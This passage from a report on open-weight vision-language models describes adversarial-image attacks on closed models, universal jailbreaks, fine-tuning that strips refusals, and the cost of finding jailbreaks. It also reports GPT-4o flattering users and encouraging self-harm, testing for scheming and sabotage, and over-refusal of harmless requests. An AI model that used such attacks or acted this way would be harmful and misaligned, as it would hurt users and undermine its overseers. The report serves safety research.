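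Cui and colleagues attribute the attack's failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to both models being far larger than the one used to compute the image. In their tests on open models, images computed on a 7-billion-parameter model generally transferred better than those computed on a 2-billion-parameter one, and larger targets were harder to attack. If they are right, releasing larger open models would make attacks on closed ones easier. But the two closed models may also have had better safety training or separate filters, and nobody outside the companies can tell what stopped the attack.

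### Making closed models misread a picture

Other researchers have the more modest goal of altering a photograph so slightly that people still see the original, but a closed model describes a different picture, called the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, did this with M-Attack, which changes the photograph until several public versions of CLIP represent it much as they represent the target.

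*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, an improved version of the method. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduced a third version, VISTA. VISTA first covers parts of the photograph and records how an open VLM's answers change, then concentrates the alterations where they are likely to matter most.

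All three studies measure success in the same two ways. For the looser measure, the closed model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and another model rates how similar the two descriptions are. A rating of about 0.3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as a success. For the stricter measure, the description of the altered photograph must cover all the keywords chosen in advance for the target, such as "kid, eating, cake". The main tests used 100 pairs of pictures and changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255.

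| Closed model | Attack | Description resembles the target (%) | All keywords present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 95 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | M-Attack | 95 | 15 |
| o1 | M-Attack | 94 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 78 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 29 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | M-Attack | 37 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | VISTA | 93 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | VISTA | 81 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA | 64 | 10 |
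| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 61 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 48 |

Descriptions rarely reach the 0.3 threshold by chance, even though it sounds low. AttackVLM, an older attack, scored at most 4% on the closed models in all three studies. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also had people check 300 results, and these checks agreed with the automatic rating 93.7% of the time. The attacks evidently change what the model reports. Keyword rates are much lower, which shows that the attacker can usually plant the general subject of a picture but not every detail.

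Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3. Some of o3's responses mentioned odd marks in the picture but still described the planted content. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text, after the same kind of vision component that other models use has misread the picture.

Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool either. The original M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 96% on GPT-5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra, which looks like progress by OpenAI. On Anthropic's models, its success rate fell from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rose to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 9% and 85% figures come from different teams, which used different target pictures and judges, and neither team tested both models, so it's unclear how much of the jump is due to the model.

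Attacks work less well when they change the image less. When Zhao and colleagues limited the change to 4 steps out of 255, every attack they tried was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Why a misreading transfers better than a jailbreak

The studies' results are consistent once we separate attacks that make a model misread a photograph from attacks that jailbreak it. To cause a misreading, the attacker has to give the photograph features that many encoders recognise. Encoders learn from similar pictures and have to capture what those pictures show, so if several of them represent an altered photograph as a cake, another probably will too. Each connector then passes "cake" on to its language model in its own way. The differences between connectors seem to block universal jailbreaks, but they don't prevent this kind of misreading.

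Schaeffer and colleagues' images had no such constraint, because the program computed them through the whole model and could exploit any peculiarity of the model's connector. Cui and colleagues made it harder for their program to rely on exact pixel values, and shapes resembling text appeared in the image. They think many models can interpret these shapes, which would explain why their attack, UltraBreak, transfers better than earlier jailbreaks.

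A jailbreak must also overcome the target's refusals, while an attack that makes a model describe a dog as a cake only has to cause a mistake. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to launder money, in different ways and with different success. This may be why UltraBreak had so little effect on GPT-5, while VISTA made the same model misread 93% of the altered photographs.

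Some jailbreaks use a new picture for each request. *FigStep*, which puts written instructions in a picture, succeeded 67% of the time on average across five open models in Cui and colleagues' tests on one set of requests, compared with 71% for UltraBreak. A malicious user can easily make a new picture each time, so the failure of universal images to transfer does little to protect closed models. But *FigStep* doesn't use a model's weights, so its success isn't a reason to withhold open models.

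The stranger who targets the woman's email assistant wants it to write a particular command, and none of these studies attempted that on a closed model. Someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past a website's filter has an easier goal. If the site uses a closed VLM to screen uploads, it may be enough for the model to describe a weapon as a kitchen tool. The looser measure is closer to this goal, but it doesn't check whether the description still mentions the original content. A model that reported both the weapon and the tool might count as fooled in these tests and still stop the upload.

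### What another open release would add

The evidence on attacks that make models misread pictures is fairly recent. M-Attack-V2 did better than earlier attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic still offered in December 2026, and on GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The evidence on universal jailbreaks is older, because the newest closed models Cui and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. None of the studies covers the most capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in December 2026.

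Withholding the next open VLM would not stop attackers from making closed models misread pictures. M-Attack-V2 reached its 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra using only versions of CLIP, which people have already downloaded. But using additional open models makes the attack stronger. When Zhao and colleagues added the small open VLM InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions, the success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

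With the open-weight Qwen3-VL as its guide, the VISTA attack had a 64% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 20% for the best earlier attack. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used Claude itself as the guide, which took 121 queries per picture, the rate was only six points higher. An attacker with a good open VLM can therefore do almost as well without first sending suspicious queries to the closed service.

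Since Qwen3-VL is already public, releasing another VLM of the same kind would probably add little risk. It would add more if the new model were closely related to a closed product, such as a smaller version of it with the same encoder.

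## Can safeguards last once the weights are public?

A VLM's developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, published a filter to run beside it, or kept dangerous material out of its training data. How long these safeguards last after the model is downloaded depends on who has it. A man trying to find his former partner's address will remove whatever safeguards he can. A school that installs the model for its pupils wants the safeguards to work, and its main risk is that they fail without anyone noticing.

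### Refusals after further training

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so Thinking Machines does not count them as a durable safeguard. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who wants a model without refusals may therefore not need to do the fine-tuning themselves.

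Researchers have tried to make refusals and similar safeguards survive retraining. The developers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attacked the same methods, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

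Users who mean no harm can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even by fine-tuning it on harmless data. The risk is greater if some of the data are harmful. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight VLM from Google, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning how harmful or biased they were, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

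Before the fine-tuning, the model's answers to questions about pictures had an average severity score of 1.4. Afterwards the average was 70.7 on those questions and 41.2 on text-only questions. These scores are not the percentage of answers that were harmful.

When Gulati and Raval made the smallest change to the weights that they tried, the text-only score stayed at 1.2 but the score with pictures was 39.1. A company that tested this model only with text would have missed the problem. However, the two sets of questions differed and all the harmful training examples contained pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals are always weaker with pictures. They also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. That score and its margin of error match the result for the smallest change to two decimal places, so one may be a copying mistake.

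If the school fine-tunes its VLM on its own worksheets, it should therefore test the refusals again afterwards, with pictures as well as text.

### Guard models and who keeps them running

Guard models are classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Most sort content into fixed categories of harm, but the right categories depend on the product. A description of how a computer virus works may be appropriate in a tool for security staff but not in one for schools.

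In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight guard model with 3 billion parameters that lets the operator write the rule. The operator supplies a text, a picture or both, together with a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" As *Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns them into a score:

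score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the numbers are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 0.73. The standard threshold is 0.5, so the system would flag this content. An operator who lowers the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content.

Developers usually report a guard model's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags:

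F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are harmful, and a guard model flags 110 pictures, 88 of them harmful. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 88% and its F1 score is 83.8%. It misses 12 harmful pictures and blocks 22 harmless ones. Shieldstral's average F1 score on three picture tests is also 83.8%, although its mix of errors may be different.

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* compares it with other guard models, including Google's ShieldGemma 2, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard, a classifier for images.

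| F1 score (%) | Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | ShieldGemma 2 (4 billion) | LlavaGuard (7 billion) | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, VLGuard | 97.7 | 61.3 | 69.5 | 59.9 |
| Pictures, UnsafeBench | 81.8 | 54.9 | 63.9 | 30.8 |
| Pictures, LlavaGuard's own test | 72.0 | 56.2 | 81.4 | 21.9 |
| Written requests, WildGuardTest | 88.1 | – | – | 74.3 |

Mistral made these measurements itself. LlavaGuard scores highest only on its own test, which suggests that part of a guard model's score reflects how closely its definition of harm matches the test's. Llama Guard 4's low scores on pictures may also come from a mismatch in definitions, so they don't prove that it misses four out of five dangerous images. Even so, the scores show that an operator can't assume a guard model that works well on text will also work well on pictures.

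Pictures are harder partly because there are fewer training examples. Shieldstral's training data contain about 50 million text examples and 4.5 million with images. Mistral's team could use a language model to write harmful text but could not produce harmful pictures. To compensate, it used ordinary photographs as examples of safe content and varied the questions about them.

Shieldstral runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the school could use it to check both the pupils' requests and the VLM's answers. Mistral warns that disguised text, such as text in code, makes it less reliable. According to The Decoder, two guard models that reason before they answer do better than Shieldstral on rules unlike those in its training data.

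The woman with the email assistant could in principle have Shieldstral check whether each command sends private information to a stranger, but Mistral's published tests don't cover this use. An attacker might also alter a picture to mislead Shieldstral, as Meta found with one of its own guard models.

None of this hinders the man with the photograph, who does not have to install the filter. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same point about monitoring and banning users, which also require control over access to the model.

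### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals and filters block access to knowledge that the model still has. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the model may have no such knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data.

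A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological weapons research. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main round of training. In the milder version, a classifier checked some of these documents and kept those it classified as safe. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

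The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about the same on other subjects.

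O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal values when a dangerous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas the filtered models did not regain the knowledge. Filtering can therefore hinder malicious users and also keep the safeguard from failing when someone fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose.

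The resistance is large compared with earlier methods but small in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be harder to obtain. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and text that teaches truly dangerous skills would require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how good an attacker's data would have to be, though a well-funded group might have a better chance of succeeding than a lone amateur.

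Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The model adds less in such cases because the attacker already has the passage, though the model may still help the attacker understand it.

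Filtering training data seems to suit some harms better than others. Models trained on data filtered for toxic language were not consistently harder to turn towards harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Even for precise knowledge, results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test that found the filtering used for OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective, and say that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain the difference. Thinking Machines also raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the missing facts by general reasoning, which is hard to test with a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

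Developers may be able to strengthen the effect of filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Bringing a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression can make the model somewhat worse at other subjects, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

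### Whether filtering would work for pictures

All these experiments used language models without vision, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a VLM. O'Brien and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work, and Casper and colleagues list extending filtering to other kinds of data among 16 unsolved problems.

The nearest evidence comes from image generators, and it is discouraging. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. They tested each version with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to provoke unsafe output. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the output was unsafe. Removing all of those pictures only reduced this to 16.6%, and a stricter filter, which discarded anything flagged by any of four classifiers, reduced it to 13.6%. Further training of the 16.6%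 version on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction from removing the unsafe pictures.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied a proposal to remove all pictures of children from the training data of image generators. Using a harmless subject as a stand-in, they concluded that current filtering methods give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, so removing one kind of picture doesn't reliably stop them from producing it.

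*Pristine Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which the generator learns from unsafe pictures but stores what is specific to the unsafe subject in a separate branch that the developer can remove before release. From a picture of a gun, for example, the main part of the model can still learn about light and shadow. This approach produced fewer unsafe pictures than training on everything and better pictures than training only on safe data. The safety of an open-weight release would also depend on how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to replace the missing branch.

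VLMs produce text, so these results may not carry over to them. VLMs also pose a problem of their own, because their knowledge comes from several rounds of training, often by different organisations. The developers of LLaVA could filter their instruction data, but not the text used to train Vicuna or the captioned images used to train CLIP, which may be where LLaVA's ability to recognise Elon Musk came from. A developer who wanted a VLM without knowledge of some subject would also need an encoder and a language model that lacked it.

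Users can also easily supply missing information with pictures. If a VLM can read text in images, a photograph of a page from a laboratory manual may work as well as the typed passage did in O'Brien and colleagues' test.

Filtering would probably make little difference to the man with the photograph, because finding a house from a picture takes general skills such as reading street signs and recognising building styles. A developer who removed everything that teaches those skills would have a VLM of little use to anyone.

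### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Because safeguards may not last, a developer can ask how dangerous the model would be without them. Thinking Machines did this before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, which take text, images and audio.

Its internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, the ability to apply that knowledge, and ordinary misuse. One set paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and with text, pictures and sound. This shows whether a model refuses too much or too little. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

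Four outside organisations also had early access:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model notices that it is being tested |

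Thinking Machines reports that it found no abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that from existing open-weight models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions gave no more help than comparable open models already did. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

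Testing a version without refusals is the right approach, because that is the version a malicious user will have. But the developer drew the conclusion itself, about a product it wanted to release, and its post summarises the results without giving scores. The compliant versions were tested only on weapons and cyberattacks, so the study provides little evidence about stalking or surveillance, where vision matters most. The tests also measured only what Inkling could do once it stopped refusing, and an attacker with good data may be able to teach it more.

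### What other developers report

Few developers report even this much. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of a popular 2025 model from each of ten developers. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing a version fine-tuned for harm. The others may have done more than they documented, and several publish separate guard models. But someone choosing between these models has little evidence of how well their safeguards hold up.

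Some recent models barely refuse dangerous requests to begin with. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release in June 2026.

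Refusing all security requests would also hurt defenders, who need help with the same tasks. The hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that such benefits are overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can.

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. For the next version, GLM-5.3, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Stronger refusals may help people who use the model as published, but they won't stop anyone who retrains it.

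### Repair, recall and the jailbreaking of closed models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

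For honest users of an open-weight model, a corrected version is often enough. Zong and colleagues repaired LLaVA's refusals in under an hour, so a repair need not take long. A school using the model, for example, only has to hear about the new version and install it.

Faulty copies stay in use, however, and are hard to find. Developers can hide a watermark, a kind of signature, in a model's weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to see whether one derives from the other, but doing this across all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods don't yet handle models made by merging several others. Better tracing would help hosting sites remove harmful versions and warn people who use a faulty one, but it couldn't reach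 copies on private computers.

Supporters of open release can reply that closed models get jailbroken too. FAR.AI, the non-profit that tested whether Inkling would help with weapons, gives strong evidence of this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

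FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both broke for less than $300. An attack that worked on Grok in every field cost $58 to find, and one limited to cyberattacks cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000.

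These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. With expert help, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. It also held back some attacks, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses that the tests didn't reveal.

The results weaken any claim that a model is safe just because it is closed. In July 2026, a malicious user could have got dangerous help from Grok for less than the price of a meal for two. But FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, already in use at other companies. xAI and Google could add those defences to their services for all their users at once. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* suggests that such work can slow attackers down. His team at the UK AI Security Institute broke every model it tested, but the time needed for some of them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The team also found open-weight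 models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

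## What can outsiders learn from open weights that a closed service does not show?

Supporters of open release expect outsiders to find flaws that a developer has missed. How much outsiders can find depends on their access. Some flaws are visible in a model's answers, which anyone can collect from a closed service. Others are visible only in the values the model computes while producing an answer, or in its training images and text.

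| Audit | Example of a question it can answer | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does the model give dangerous advice about a photograph? | Permission to send queries |
| Internals | Did the model detect the danger before it gave the bad advice? | The weights, or a service that runs the auditor's analyses on them |
| Training data | Did the model learn from illegal pictures? | The data |

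Anyone can audit the behaviour and internals of an open-weight model, but they can audit its training data only if the developer publishes it, as Ai2 does for Molmo 3.

### Why queries fall short

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because without it an auditor has no direct evidence about the specific system. An auditor can also repeat queries easily without knowing how the system works, and the results match what users will get.

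While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and give several reasons why queries are not enough.

Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss a fault that appears only with unusual ones. Their tests can therefore prove that a model has a fault, but not that it has none.

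Querying a closed service also tests the model and any separate filters together. If the service refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible, as with the failed UltraBreak attacks.

A developer who knows the test questions can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

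Casper and colleagues describe a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries can only produce examples of this behavior. An auditor who can see the model's internal activations can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a list of unbiased answers, although a better classifier might still succeed.

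### Reading a picture layer by layer

The visual tokens that enter a language model are not words, but researchers can check which words they come to resemble. A language model normally applies an output matrix, W, after its last layer to give every token in its vocabulary a score. A technique called the logit lens applies the same matrix earlier:

scores at layer l = W · (internal values at layer l)

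The auditor does this at the position of each image patch and notes the highest-scoring token. Neo, Ong and colleagues tried it on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). In the later layers, the top tokens at many positions matched what was in that part of the picture. Patches of a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for a sweater with diamonds and crosses. In a similar test in *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches showing a plate gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

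These were selected examples. Across 170 pictures with a large object, Neo and colleagues found that an average of 23.7% of the object's positions gave its name. They used the best layer for each picture, so the rate at any fixed layer would be lower. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the figure was 6.5%.

A low count of interpretable visual tokens may partly result from the technique used to read them. *LatentLens* (2026) compared three techniques and concluded that the two older ones, including the logit lens, underestimate how many tokens are interpretable. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of visual tokens were interpretable in the lower layers of every model tested, but 60% to 80% were interpretable in two late layers of models built on Olmo. An auditor who finds no trace of an object at one layer therefore can't conclude that the model has missed it.

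A readable token may also have no effect on the answer. To find out which tokens matter, Neo and colleagues replaced some of them with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 other pictures. They then counted how often LLaVA-1.5 stopped identifying an object.

| Visual tokens replaced (average number) | Missing from the description (%) | Yes-or-no answer now wrong (%) | Answer to an open question now wrong (%) |
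|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own (12.6) | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| The object's own and their neighbours (33.4) | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Those the gradient marks as important (40) | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random ones (40) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The information about an object is therefore mostly in the tokens where the object is, and some has spread to their neighbours. The exact percentages are less certain, because Neo and colleagues collected 4,318 pictures but the figures in the first two columns of results are all consistent with a sample of about 40. The same tests on another model, LLaVA-Phi, gave larger effects for the object and its neighbours, from 83% to 96%.

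A hospital could use this method to check whether a VLM that reports a fracture relies on the bone or on a label in the corner of the scan. With a closed service, the hospital could run a cruder version by covering part of the scan. Open weights also let researchers trace how information moves through the model. Neo and colleagues blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Doing this in the first ten layers made no difference, but doing it in every layer cut performance by a third.

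### Where a model loses a hazard

The same kind of experiment can show why a model gives dangerous advice. Some of the hardest cases involve compositional harm, in which a harmless picture and a harmless request are dangerous together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) gives an example in which the user shares a view of the ground from a rooftop and asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. A model that considers only the words will encourage someone who may be about to jump.

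In October 2026, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues studied such cases in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region. In one pair, the item on a child's saucer is a laundry detergent pod in only one picture. For each picture, they asked three open-weight VLMs whether the picture and request together were safe. They also asked a perception question, such as whether the item on the saucer was a detergent pod.

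| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both perception answers right (of 60) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Pairs with both safety verdicts right (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Dangerous pictures judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, perception question answered correctly | 19 | 30 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model labelled a dangerous picture safe, it had the relevant fact but did not use it. Gemma missed the fewest dangers, but it also labelled 22 of the 60 safe pictures dangerous, so some of its success came from a general tendency to label pictures dangerous.

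An outsider could have made this table with a closed service, since it requires only answers. Finding where the models went wrong required the weights. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ran a model on both pictures of a pair, copied some internal values from the safe run into the dangerous one, and measured how far the verdict moved:

recovery = (P_patched − P_dangerous) / (P_safe − P_dangerous)

Each P is the probability the model gives to the verdict "safe". Suppose P is 0.9 for the harmless saucer and 0.1 for the one with the pod. If copying one set of values raises the second probability to 0.5, the recovery is 0.5, so those values account for about half the difference between the two original probabilities.

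In pairs the models judged correctly, the verdict moved through each model in three steps. In the early layers, the visual tokens of the altered region carried much of it. Copying them gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, versus at most 0.02 for as many random visual tokens. In the middle layers, the text after the picture carried the verdict. That text is identical in both runs, so its values can differ only because the model has combined it with the picture. From a certain layer on (layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL), the last input position carried almost the whole verdict.

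When a model missed a hazard it had perceived, the information was lost between the picture and the text after it. The visual tokens of the altered region changed as much as they did in pairs the model judged correctly. But the values for the text shifted only 9% to 20% as far as in those pairs when the question was about safety, compared with 75% to 85% as far when it was about what the picture showed.

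The researchers used this diagnosis to repair the models, by making the text give more weight to the visual tokens most likely to push the verdict towards "dangerous". On pairs the researchers hadn't used to choose the settings, the models then caught 32 of 59 hazards they had perceived but failed to flag, compared with 18 for the best alternative. The number of pairs with both verdicts right rose from 66 to 93 out of 180, so the models had not simply begun to call everything dangerous.

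The repair requires no retraining, so a school that runs an open VLM could apply it without waiting for the developer. But the experiments used short yes-or-no verdicts and did not establish that the repair makes ordinary conversations safer.

### A high score from 1,400 examples

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* introduced SIUO, a test of compositional harm with 167 human-written cases. In 2024, GPT-4V did best of the 15 models tested, giving safe answers to 53.29% of the cases. Human judges also recorded whether each answer was useful, because a model can be rated safe for refusing to answer even when the refusal doesn't help the user.

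Developers have since trained models for such cases. *Compositional Unalignment*, from November 2026, tested how much work a good score takes. The paper took 700 ordinary photographs and had Qwen3-VL write two requests for each, one harmless and one dangerous only when combined with the photograph. It paired each request with a helpful answer or a refusal, which gave 1,400 training examples, none from SIUO. It then compared the result with Pragma-VL, a method that has four training stages and uses about 123,000 annotated examples.

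| | Safe answers on SIUO (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.3 | 0.2 |
| After training on 1,400 examples | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| After Pragma-VL | 61.1 | 42.3 |

The method that needed fewer resources scored higher and refused far fewer harmless requests. Its examples were all about compositional harm, which gave it an advantage over Pragma-VL, whose data also covered other subjects. An AI model judged these answers, so the scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4V's.

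The study then examined the models' internals and found that a model can score well even when its safety is fragile. A school choosing between two models by their SIUO scores could not detect this.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Some faults come from the training data. The German non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and some open versions of CLIP. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating after another researcher noticed keywords suggesting that a public dataset contained images of child sexual abuse.

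*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known abuse images. Thiel found them mainly by using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a picture's data. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so a program can check for matches without anyone looking at the pictures. He also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find new candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images in total, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

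LAION had filtered the data for such material before publishing it, but the filters missed these links. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It then compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes and links from child protection organisations, as well as Thiel's list (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably already dead, and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024.

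LAION also complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before the report came out. With earlier notice, it could have taken the links down sooner. A drawback of open data is that anyone who can audit the list can also follow the links.

LAION could not clean the copies that others held, so it urged their owners to delete them or switch to the new version, and published the information they needed to remove the suspect links. Models already trained on the old data were harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing image generators trained on it where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but this did not affect copies on private computers.

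When the data are private, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what they contain. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for training. Amazon says it removed them before training and that many were false alarms, because it set its detector to err towards flagging too much. Nobody outside the company can check how much the scan missed. Amazon also gave almost no information about where the material came from, and the US clearinghouse that receives such reports said it could not act on Amazon's.

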